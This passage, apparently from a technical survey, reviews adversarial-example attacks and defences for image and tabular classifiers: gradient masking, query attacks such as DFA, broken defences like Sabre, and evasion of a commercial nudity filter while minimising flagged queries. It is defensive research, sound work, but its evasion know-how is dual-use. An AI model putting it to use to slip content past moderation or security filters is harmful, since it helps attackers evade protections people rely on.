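Another attack in the comparison replaces the nearest-neighbour classifier with a smooth approximation and follows the approximation's gradient. With one neighbour, the resulting changes were 1.5 to 6.4 times the exact minimum. On most datasets they were also larger than those found by the label-only attack, which uses the real classifier's answers.

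Yang and colleagues also propose a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes as few training examples as possible so that any two with different labels are at least a set distance apart, then trains the classifier on the rest. With pruning, the smallest change that let an exact attack succeed was 1.2 to 4.7 times as large for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers and 1.2 to 4.5 times as large for single trees. These attacks don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the improvement. By contrast, retraining on adversarial examples made the nearest-neighbour classifier easier to fool on eight of the nine datasets.

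### Binarised networks and the 0-1 loss

A binarised network is a step-like model that combines features instead of splitting on one at a time. Its weights and the outputs of its internal units can only be +1 or −1. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. For example, if a first-layer unit has the weights +1, −1 and +1 and reads three pixels with the values 120, 200 and 37, the sum is −43 and the output is −1. Changing each pixel by 14 levels in the direction that raises the sum brings it to −1, so the output stays the same. Changing each by 15 levels brings the sum to 2, and the output switches to +1.

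The gradient is zero on either side of the threshold, as in a decision tree, but small changes to many pixels add up. If a unit reads all 784 pixels of a digit, changing each pixel by one level can move the unit's sum by 784. An attack that changes two pixels at a time, as DFA does on digits, would often leave such a unit's output unchanged, while one that changes all the pixels in a block together would cross the threshold sooner.

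Exact solvers can represent these units as well. Let S be the weighted sum, which is a whole number when the inputs are integers, and let y be 1 if the unit outputs +1 and 0 otherwise. With a constant M larger than any possible sum, the conditions

S ≥ −M(1 − y) and S ≤ −1 + My

force y to take the right value. The difficulty again lies in the number of combinations, since n units have up to 2^n patterns of outputs. An attacker with full access has another option. Developers usually train binarised networks by pretending that the step has a slope, and the attacker can use the same artificial slope to choose a direction.

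A network trained on the 0-1 loss can still have a useful gradient. The 0-1 loss counts errors, so its own gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training has to rely on some form of direct search. But if the finished network has smooth internal units and returns scores, an attacker can follow or estimate the gradient of those scores. There is no useful gradient only if the units are step functions or the attacker sees just the labels. The 0-1 loss also does not reward keeping training examples away from the decision boundary, so a classifier can make few errors and still be easy to fool, as in Chen and colleagues' ten-point example.

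### Integer columns and linked features

The experiments on trees and nearest neighbours treated every feature as a real number, even pixel values. For a tree ensemble, rounding the adversarial example to integers is often harmless. If every threshold lies halfway between two consecutive integers, such as at 120.5, rounding never moves a value across a threshold, so every tree's output stays the same. But a threshold can also fall on an integer, for example at 121 if the training data contained 120 and 122 but not 121. An attack that lowers a pixel from 125 to 120.99 would cross that threshold, and rounding to 121 would undo the crossing.

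An exact attack can avoid the problem by searching integers from the start. Kantchelian and colleagues note that for a yes-or-no feature, all thresholds between 0 and 1 split the inputs the same way, so the program needs only one variable for them. The same applies to whole numbers, since "below 120.5" and "below 121" both mean 120 or less. After merging such thresholds, the attacker measures the distance to each interval as the distance to the nearest integer in it, and every solution is then a legal input. The program is no larger than before. The smallest integer change can't be smaller than the smallest real-valued one, so the published exact distances are lower limits for integer attacks on the same models.

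The usual distance measures suit tables less well than images. A change of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale is three years in an age column that runs from 0 to 100, but a yes-or-no column can't change by 0.03. If all columns are yes-or-no, every attack has an L-infinity distance of 1, however many columns it changes. Counting the changed columns works better, and Kantchelian and colleagues' program can give each column its own weight. A fraud detector's owner could set a low weight for details that a customer types in and a high one for those that a bank confirms.

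Columns may also depend on one another. Tables often store an occupation as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1. Suppose there are K of them, and p_i is 1 if column i is 0. Kantchelian and colleagues then add the condition

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1,

which rules out records with two occupations or none. A total that must equal the sum of other columns takes more work, because the variables p_i record only the interval of each value. The attacker can add a whole-number variable for each column involved, keep it within its interval, and state the sum as another linear condition. A product, such as a monthly payment multiplied by the number of months, is not linear and needs an approximation or a different solver.

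An evolutionary search handles products more easily, because it can compute the dependent columns instead of solving for them. After each random change to the free columns, the attacker recalculates the totals and products and discards any record that breaks a rule, without querying the classifier on it. DFA could do the same, but discarding records leaves fewer useful samples. When the rules are strict, a random change rarely gives a legal record, so repairing broken records would be better than discarding them.

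Even a legal combination of features may be useless to an attacker if no real object produces it. Kantchelian and colleagues work directly on the features and leave out the step that computes them from a file or message. EvadeML, a genetic algorithm and the only earlier attack on tree ensembles they knew of, instead searches for malicious PDF files that escape detection. Searching over files may be slower and can't guarantee the smallest change, but it produces files an attacker could send.

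Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that adversarial examples for tree ensembles tend to change the same fairly small set of features. They identify this set quickly and use it to speed up attacks on later examples. DFA instead picks its coordinates uniformly at random. If only 40 of a digit's 784 pixels mattered to an ensemble, a DFA step that changes two pixels would include at least one of the 40 only about 10% of the time. Restricting the draws to features that had helped before would avoid most of these wasted queries, but the attack could fail on an image that needs changes to other features.

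## Tests of defences that hide or distort gradients

Gradient masking makes a network's gradient useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation masked the gradient in this way. Other defences mask it by adding a step that rounds, randomises or otherwise disturbs the calculation an attacker would differentiate. A query attack does not use the gradient, and an attacker with full access to the network may be able to recover a usable one.

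### Three ways to spoil a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, all from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which took three forms.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step function. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 25 before the network sees it. Every value from 113 to 137 becomes 125, so the rounding function's slope at 118 is zero. But lowering a pixel from 113 to 112 changes the value the network receives from 125 to 100.

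Defences that use random numbers produce stochastic gradients. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off a random selection of a network's internal units each time it classifies an image. A gradient computed for one selection may point an attacker in an unhelpful direction for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs an image through a long chain of calculations. The gradient of the chain is the product of the slopes at its stages. With a hundred stages, a slope of 0.5 at each gives a gradient of about 10^−30, and a slope of 1.5 gives about 4 × 10^17. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby, has this problem.

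Athalye and colleagues developed an attack for each form. Their method for shattered gradients, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the classifier's answer. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the step function with a smooth approximation. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the network's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one, as if rounding had changed nothing. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

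Attackers average the gradient over several random draws when a defence is random. Averaging ten draws per step reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0% at a budget of 8 levels. When a defence uses a long chain of calculations, attackers can search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the chain leaves the image unchanged. The attack on PixelDefend, which has such a chain, used BPDA instead and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed.

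In total, Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. They did so without a query attack.

### When the attacker with less access does better

An attacker with full access can also send queries, so the best white-box attack can't be worse than the best black-box attack. If a query attack fools the classifier on more images than a gradient attack with the same perturbation budget, the gradient attack has missed some adversarial examples, and gradient masking is a likely cause.

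If a query attack succeeds on more images than a gradient attack, the defence may be hiding or distorting gradients. The gradient attack may also have stopped too early or used a poor loss, and a difference of a few images may be chance. If the query attack does no better, the defence may still be hiding or distorting gradients, because both attacks may have missed the same examples.

Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

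- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The published results for Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them, showed several such oddities. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), Sabre's designers reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of half the pixel range. An attacker with that budget can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guess. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard iterative gradient attack.

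### DFA against two defences

Bu and colleagues tested DFA on two defended systems. The first was HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser), the winning defence in a 2017 competition. HGD uses a trained network to remove noise from each image, then classifies the result. The version they attacked combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. DFA fooled HGD on all 100 of the photographs used before, with the budget raised to 32 levels in line with the competition's rules.

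They attribute this success to DFA's independence from gradients. But HGD has a usable gradient, because its denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random steps. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With a budget of 4 levels, an eighth of DFA's, the attack reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. DFA's result therefore shows that an attacker can defeat HGD without knowing that a denoiser is present, but it doesn't show that DFA can overcome gradient masking.

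The large budget also makes it unclear how much the search contributed to the result. With a budget of 32 levels, DFA's initial perturbations change a typical coordinate by about 12 levels after the attack enlarges them from its smaller grid. Its final perturbations for the undefended Inception-v3 averaged only about 4 levels. Bu and colleagues don't report how many queries the attacks on HGD took or how often random noise of the same size would have worked.

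The second system was the network in the MNIST Challenge, a public contest. Its developers defended it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. DFA fooled it on 21 of 200 images, or 10.5%. The best white-box attack then listed on the contest's page fooled it on the same 21 images and took about as long.

Adversarial training isn't meant to hide the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues believe that it doesn't. DFA's result fits that view, since its gradient-free search found nothing that the white-box attack had missed. A better attack might still succeed on some of the other 179 images. The test shows that DFA can do about as well as a strong white-box attack on a hardened network, but since gradients apparently worked here, it doesn't show that DFA has an advantage where they fail.

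### Thermometer codes

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, with more ones for brighter pixels. With ten positions, a value of 0.66 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 168 on the 0-to-255 scale, becomes 1111110000. The code changes only when the pixel value crosses a threshold, so its gradient with respect to that value is zero almost everywhere.

The designers built a white-box gradient attack for thermometer codes and also used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8 levels, the network kept 80% accuracy under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 67% on adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network. This suggested gradient masking, because the transferred examples did better than the white-box attack without using queries or the defended network's gradient.

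Athalye and colleagues then attacked the network with BPDA, replacing each threshold with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained adversarially without the codes keeps about 50%, so the codes had made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding offered no measurable protection. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8 levels, but the adapted attack reduced accuracy to 1% at 4 levels.

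Testing with transferred images exposed the problem but greatly underestimated its size. A direct query attack might have come closer to 30%, but neither group reported one in this comparison. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claim that a network keeps less than about 50% accuracy.

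### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defence makes each layer of the network discontinuous by keeping the k largest outputs and setting the others to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (3.1, 0.4, 2.2, 2.1) become (3.1, 0, 2.2, 0). If a small change to the image raises the last output from 2.1 to 2.3, the result is (3.1, 0, 0, 2.3), and the following layers receive quite different inputs. The defence's designers chose this function to make the gradient useless.

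On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 levels, they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Their tests used transfer attacks and gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly without steady progress. When they plotted the loss close to an image, it was nearly flat between sudden jumps, with several jumps within 0.1% of the pixel range, or a quarter of a level. The gradient was therefore accurate within one flat stretch but didn't predict the loss in the next.

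The successful attack estimated the slope over a much wider region. At each step, it sampled 20,000 points around the current image by randomly changing each coordinate, typically by 8 levels. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

It isn't entirely clear whether this was a query attack. The text describes estimating the slope from differences in the network's outputs, which requires only queries, but the printed formula averages gradients at the sampled points, which requires full access to the network. This matters because output differences include the effect of the jumps, while gradients taken between the jumps don't. The formula may contain a misprint, since it also divides by the size of the noise, which would make sense for output differences.

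Either way, the attack needs two million evaluations per image, about 22 times DFA's query cap. A researcher testing a defence can run these on a local machine, but few attackers could send that many queries to an online service.

Nobody has reported a DFA test on this defence. A search in whole levels would not get stuck on the flat stretches, because each step passes over several jumps. But the scores would guide the search poorly, because two nearly identical images can get very different scores. The jumps may also help an attacker. The network is deterministic, so an image that fools it through a lucky jump will fool it every time. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that PGD's early successes happened this way.

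### Rounding and Sabre

Sabre went through four versions in 2024 as Carlini attacked it and its designers changed the code. Two of them rounded the image values. Against every version, a small change to the attack restored a useful direction for altering the image.

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test code replaced the filter's true gradient with a less useful one | Used the true gradient | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
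| 2 | The "differentiable" rounding step sloped the wrong way almost everywhere | Pretended on the backward pass that rounding changed nothing | Attacks succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 21% of MNIST images |
| 3 | Rounding to eight values made the gradient zero | Left out the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final check | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 90% to 0% |
| 4 | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of every step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

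The CIFAR-10 result for the second version comes from a model that Carlini trained with the designers' code, because they had not released a trained one.

On MNIST, the second version rounded every pixel to black or white, which gives some real protection. At a budget of 76 levels, an attacker can push a pixel across the midpoint only if its stored value is between 52 and 203. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so the attacker can't change their rounded values. Rounding removes adversarial examples that depend on changing those pixels instead of hiding them, so no query attack could find them. Even so, the attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with 13% for black-and-white rounding alone in earlier work.

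Finer rounding can help the attacker. When Carlini set the second version to round to eleven values, spaced 25.5 levels apart, the success rate on MNIST rose to 100%. If pixel values were evenly spread, an attacker with the CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels could push about 63% of them across a rounding boundary, and each crossing would turn a change of at most 8 levels into one of 25.5.

Carlini lists the lack of any gradient-free attack among the flaws in Sabre's evaluation, but he didn't run one either. The choice of attack would have mattered, because NES's small probes would rarely cross a rounding boundary, while Square Attack and Parsimonious would move about 63% of the pixels they change across one. Those two attacks switch whole blocks of pixels from one end of the perturbation budget to the other.

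### Why test suites include Square Attack

AutoAttack, the standard test suite for such defences, combines several gradient attacks with Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it. Square Attack serves as a cross-check because it never uses the backward pass, so an error there, such as the one in Sabre's first version, would disrupt the gradient attacks but not Square Attack.

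Carlini writes that Sabre's designers performed no gradient-free attack, but also that they compared AutoAttack with PGD and found it no more successful. The full AutoAttack suite includes Square Attack, which is gradient-free, so they may have run only part of it. If they ran all of it, the suite failed to expose a defence that a one-line change to the attack reduced to 0% accuracy, which would be a serious reason for caution about relying on it.

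Tramèr and colleagues used gradient-free sampling to expose an inflated score for another defence, a classifier that uses generative models to judge how well an image fits each class. Gradient attacks had failed to bring its accuracy to 0% even at very large budgets. When Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations, its accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image.

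Much of the random search's success came from the classifier's unstable answers rather than from hidden adversarial examples. The classifier draws random numbers for each answer, and when Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unmodified image repeatedly, it gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. This instability is still a real weakness, because an attacker could fool the classifier just by resubmitting the original image.

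### Why a failed query attack proves little

Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Where possible, they used plain gradient descent with a better-chosen loss, and turned to other methods only when that failed. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on every defence. Croce and Hein likewise describe AutoAttack, their suite of attacks, as a complement to adaptive attacks rather than a replacement.

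The thermometer and Sabre results support this preference for adapted gradients. A few lines of code were enough to break Sabre, and the attack needed perhaps a hundred gradient steps per image, whereas a query attack may need thousands of queries. A query attack that fails after a few thousand queries may only have needed more queries. Tramèr and colleagues note that even label-only attacks can match gradient attacks when they run until they stop improving, but a test with a query limit may end before then.

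Gradient attacks aren't always stronger than gradient-free ones. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a defender rounds a network's output scores very finely. This makes the gradient zero, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the scores of two sufficiently different images. An attacker with full access could also remove the rounding step, but not every defence can be removed so easily.

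A query attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the scores change too much. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues searched for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence detected at most 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. DFA stops at its first success, so its images probably lie close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the classifier's answer. The defence might therefore reject many of them unless the attacker used a different objective.

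Randomised defences cause more trouble for a query attack because every score contains noise. DFA accepts the first image that gets a wrong answer. If a classifier errs at random 10% of the time, then in 41% of attacks at least one of DFA's five opening images will appear to succeed, even if the perturbations have no effect. The attacker can guard against this by submitting each apparent success several more times. For two randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

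Averaging several answers per image would make the scores more reliable but multiply the number of queries. White-box attackers also have to average, but their attacks need far fewer steps. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its designers said it was computationally impossible for an attack to average over so many random patterns. Athalye and colleagues did it by sampling the patterns, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

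### Newer defences that quantise images

Quantising an image means restricting its pixels to a small set of values, and it doesn't have to hide the gradient. Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, use coarse copies of the images only during training. They add a penalty to the training loss,

λ · ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖²,

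where g gives the network's class scores before their conversion to probabilities, q(x) is the coarse copy of image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network learns to give similar scores to both versions, and so to rely less on fine detail. The finished classifier has no rounding step, so an attacker can follow its gradient as usual.

Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, quantise the image before classification. They cut it into small patches, add random noise, and replace each patch with the closest of a few typical patches. In one variant the patches overlap, and the defence combines their replacements. They tested against PGD with 20 or 40 steps and report no tests with query attacks.

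Their results include one of the warning signs, a slow decline in accuracy as the attack budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one version fell from 78% without an attack to 68% at 8 levels and 62% at 16. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, fell from 79% to 47% and 22%. The slow decline could mean that the defence is very robust, or that PGD couldn't make use of the larger budget. Dong and Mao also offer a theoretical guarantee, but it depends on how much an attack can change the distribution of quantised images. They estimated this numerically, and the estimates were very sensitive to a setting of the statistical model.

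The dithering defence of May 2026 has been tested more extensively. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to one of K permitted values, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't reached yet. A blur then smooths the resulting dots. The defence processes images before they reach a ready-made vision model, which needs no retraining.

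With K = 3 and the blur, accuracy on unattacked photographs fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. SIA, a gradient attack that averages over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered accuracy to 79.6% at a budget of 3 levels, compared with 0.4% for the undefended model. Belousov and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the dithering. These attackers sometimes or always quantised the image during the attack and computed the gradient as if quantising had changed nothing. The best lowered accuracy only to 77.3%.

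The details make this adapted attack look weak. When the attacker used the same number of values as the defence and quantised the image half of the time, accuracy was 81.0%, higher than when the attacker ignored the defence. When the attacker always quantised, accuracy was 89.9%. Knowing about the defence should never make an attacker do worse, because the attacker can ignore that knowledge. Belousov and colleagues report that always quantising also made the attack fail on the undefended model, where accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6%, which they attribute to over-constrained gradients. The 89.9% is therefore little evidence that the defence works.

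The adapted attack, as they describe it, also leaves out the blur. A blur is differentiable, so an attacker could include it, and Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence wherever possible. The omission could matter because the blur made a large difference in these tests. With K = 4, the adapted attack lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the defence had no blur and by 2.1 when it did.

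Belousov and colleagues ran no query attacks. They describe a white-box attacker as strictly stronger than a black-box one. A white-box attacker does have more access, but a gradient attack can still be weaker than a query attack. Dithering suits a query test because it isn't random, so the same image always gets the same score. It also roughly preserves the average brightness of each area, so perturbations that brighten or darken whole blocks, as those of Square Attack and Parsimonious do, should partly survive both the dithering and the blur. If either attack reduced accuracy well below 77.3% on the same photographs, that would show that the gradient attacks had missed adversarial examples.

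## Evidence from deployed systems and from defences that watch queries

In most of the tests so far, researchers ran the models themselves, so queries were free and the attacker could often see every score. A deployed image service accepts files, so every image an attacker submits has integer values. The service may resize or compress the image before classifying it, and may return only a label or a coarse rating. It may also charge for queries and limit how many a user can send.

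Resizing can cancel small changes. For example, a service might halve an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. Raising one pixel by 1 level then raises the average by only a quarter of a level, and rounding removes the change. Raising all four pixels by 1 level raises the average by a full level, which survives rounding. A search that changes whole blocks should therefore lose less to resizing than one that changes scattered pixels, which is what DFA does on digits.

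### An attack on a commercial filter

Ilyas and colleagues, who developed the NES attack, fooled Google's Cloud Vision service in 2018. Later demonstrations on commercial services often used very few images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that researchers had tried the boundary attack and QEBA, both label-only methods, on only three to five images because the services charge for queries.

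Their own test used 200 images and a commercial detector of nudity and adult content. The detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as flagged. They attacked it with RayS, the label-only corner search, and limited its steps to whole levels because the service accepts only integer pixel values. RayS took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 levels. The changes were noticeable but left the content recognisable.

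A modified RayS had reached a median of 8 levels on three models that the researchers ran themselves. They think the commercial detector was harder to fool because RayS cannot detect improvements of less than one level when steps are whole levels. This is plausible, but the detector is also a different model. Repeating the other tests with whole-level steps would show how much of the difference comes from those steps.

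DFA would have trouble with the five-point rating, because nearly all of its candidates would get the same rating as the original image.

### What a flagged query costs

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for an attack on a security system. An ordinary photograph costs the sender almost nothing, but one that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They measure the cost of an attack as

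cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number the filter flags, c₀ the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests of five label-only attacks on ImageNet, at least half of the queries received the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

Many of these queries come from binary searches for the decision boundary. Suppose a filter accepts an image that differs from the original by 40 levels. A binary search tries 20 levels next, then 10 or 30, and the filter flags about half of the attempts. A line search instead tries 39, 38 and so on until the filter flags an image. It finds the boundary with one flagged query but may need up to 40 queries.

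Replacing binary searches with line searches, along with other changes, reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The table shows how many more unflagged queries this required on ImageNet. OPT is Cheng and colleagues' distance-measuring attack.

| Attack | Modification | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Line search | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times as many |
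| HSJA | Line search and OPT's gradient estimate | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times as many |
| RayS | Line search that can stop early | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times as many |
| RayS | Coarse line search, then a fine one, with early stopping | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |

The changes to RayS are clearly worthwhile, but those to HSJA may not be. The original HSJA made 1,752 queries, 953 of which were flagged. The modified version avoids about 340 flagged queries but adds about 1.1 million unflagged ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that it is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad, based on Facebook's and Twitter's published rules.

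Against the commercial detector, the modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, while total queries rose from 225 to 311. The increase was probably small because a line search over integer images has at most 255 steps, compared with up to 1,000 at the finer step size used in the other tests. The detector didn't penalise flagged queries, so the saving is an estimate of what an attacker would gain against a service that does.

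Unflagged queries can also use up an attacker's accounts. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) calculate that the modified HSJA can send about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. With a limit of 2,400 posts a day and a new account each time the attacker reaches it, the unflagged queries would use up about 400 accounts and the flagged ones about 10. Their search gives flagged queries more weight than unflagged ones and splits the remaining interval according to the ratio of the two weights. This gives a binary search when the weights are equal and a line search when the ratio is infinite. At a ratio of 1,000, the weighted query total for a standard binary search is about 2.5 times that of their search. For complete attacks, they report improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

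Even the reduced numbers may be too high. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

### Searches that start on the flagged side

The same argument applies even more strongly to DFA and similar searches. DFA starts with small changes to the original image and stops at the first success, so a filter with only two answers would flag every image before the final batch. DFA's untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 averaged 4,746 queries, of which such a filter would have flagged at least 4,743. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so an attack of that length would reach that limit more than 670 times for one image.

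GenAttack, Square Attack and Parsimonious also start near the original and stop at the first success. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues call existing score-based attacks "blatantly non-stealthy". They also doubt that any security-critical system would return confidence scores.

Their remedy can't be applied to these searches, which don't measure a distance to the boundary and so have no binary search to replace. A population search could instead start with images the filter accepts and move them towards the original. That alone would not keep the number of flagged queries low, since the boundary attack starts this way and 84% of its queries were flagged.

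### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They also examined data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used techniques known for decades.

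This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses optimisation. The data include only pages the detector was unsure about, so they exclude any page it confidently judged harmless. Public databases may also omit attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede "We cannot prove it (yet)" when discussing whether real attackers compute gradients.

The findings are less informative about gradient-free search. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, notes that outsiders can't normally query these systems. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers an attacker who tries random variations and keeps the best. This is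 closer to DFA, but the attacker is assumed rather than observed in practice.

Expertise can replace search, as a 2021 anti-phishing contest showed. Participants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the lower count may have taken more human time, which query counts don't measure.

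A real system may also give a search too little feedback. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on queries. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so an attacker would struggle to tell which change had helped. DFA needs that information after every batch.

Researchers have paid little attention to these conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these 88, 78 considered only deep learning, and just three gave a cost in money. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the six most studied kinds of attack all apply in practice, but that researchers often assume more access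 than attackers have.

Some supposedly real-world cases are also demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. The test on the nudity detector was also a demonstration. It shows that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to mount one.

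### Detecting runs of similar images

A service can keep a record of submitted images and look for long runs of near-copies. This needs no change to the model, so it works for a tree ensemble as well as a neural network. It also applies to label-only attacks, since it doesn't depend on what the service returns.

DFA should be unusually easy to detect in this way. On photographs, each new image shares more than 99.8% of its values with its parent. Even two independent draws at a budget of 10 levels differ by at most 20 levels at any pixel. A detector would still have to distinguish these images from legitimate near-copies, such as photo bursts or edited versions, and compare images across accounts.

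Debenedetti and colleagues don't count this kind of detection when they score attacks. Counting it could change their conclusions, because their modified attacks avoid flagged queries by sending more unflagged ones, and successive images in a line search are nearly identical. An attack that the content filter rarely flags could therefore be easier to detect from the record of queries.

### Adding noise

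Random noise makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change helped. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared three random defences with two that reshape the scores. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a cap of 1,000 queries per image. Bandits, Square Attack and Sign had a budget of 12.75 levels. BruSLe instead limits how many pixels it changes and chooses which to replace with pixels from a fixed artificial image.

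| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandits | Square Attack | Sign | BruSLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Noise added to the image | 1% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Noise added to the scores | 0.6% | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Scores multiplied by a random factor | 0% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
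| Gradient confusion | 0% | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

Adding noise to the image more than halved the success rate of Bandits, which estimates a gradient. It reduced Square Attack's success rate by only a fifth and didn't reduce BruSLe's. This is probably because Square Attack and BruSLe compare images that differ greatly, so the effects of the differences stand out from the noise. DFA also ranks candidate images, but late in a run they differ from their parents in only a few values, so noise could disturb its ranking more. Javeri and colleagues didn't test DFA or GenAttack.

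An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query, but this doesn't help against defences that reshape the scores by a fixed rule, because they return the same answer each time.

### Dashed Line Defense

AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) changes the returned scores so that an attacker's improvement often looks like a setback. In *Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026), Fu, Guo and Luo showed that attackers can exploit the regular pattern in these changes, and proposed a less predictable one. Their defence, DLD, changes the difference between the two highest scores but not the predicted class.

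DLD divides the possible leads into periods of length 6, and each period into bands 0.12 wide. If r is the amount by which the true lead exceeds the start of its period, the returned lead is the start plus

1.8 + 0.7r or 1.8 − 0.3r,

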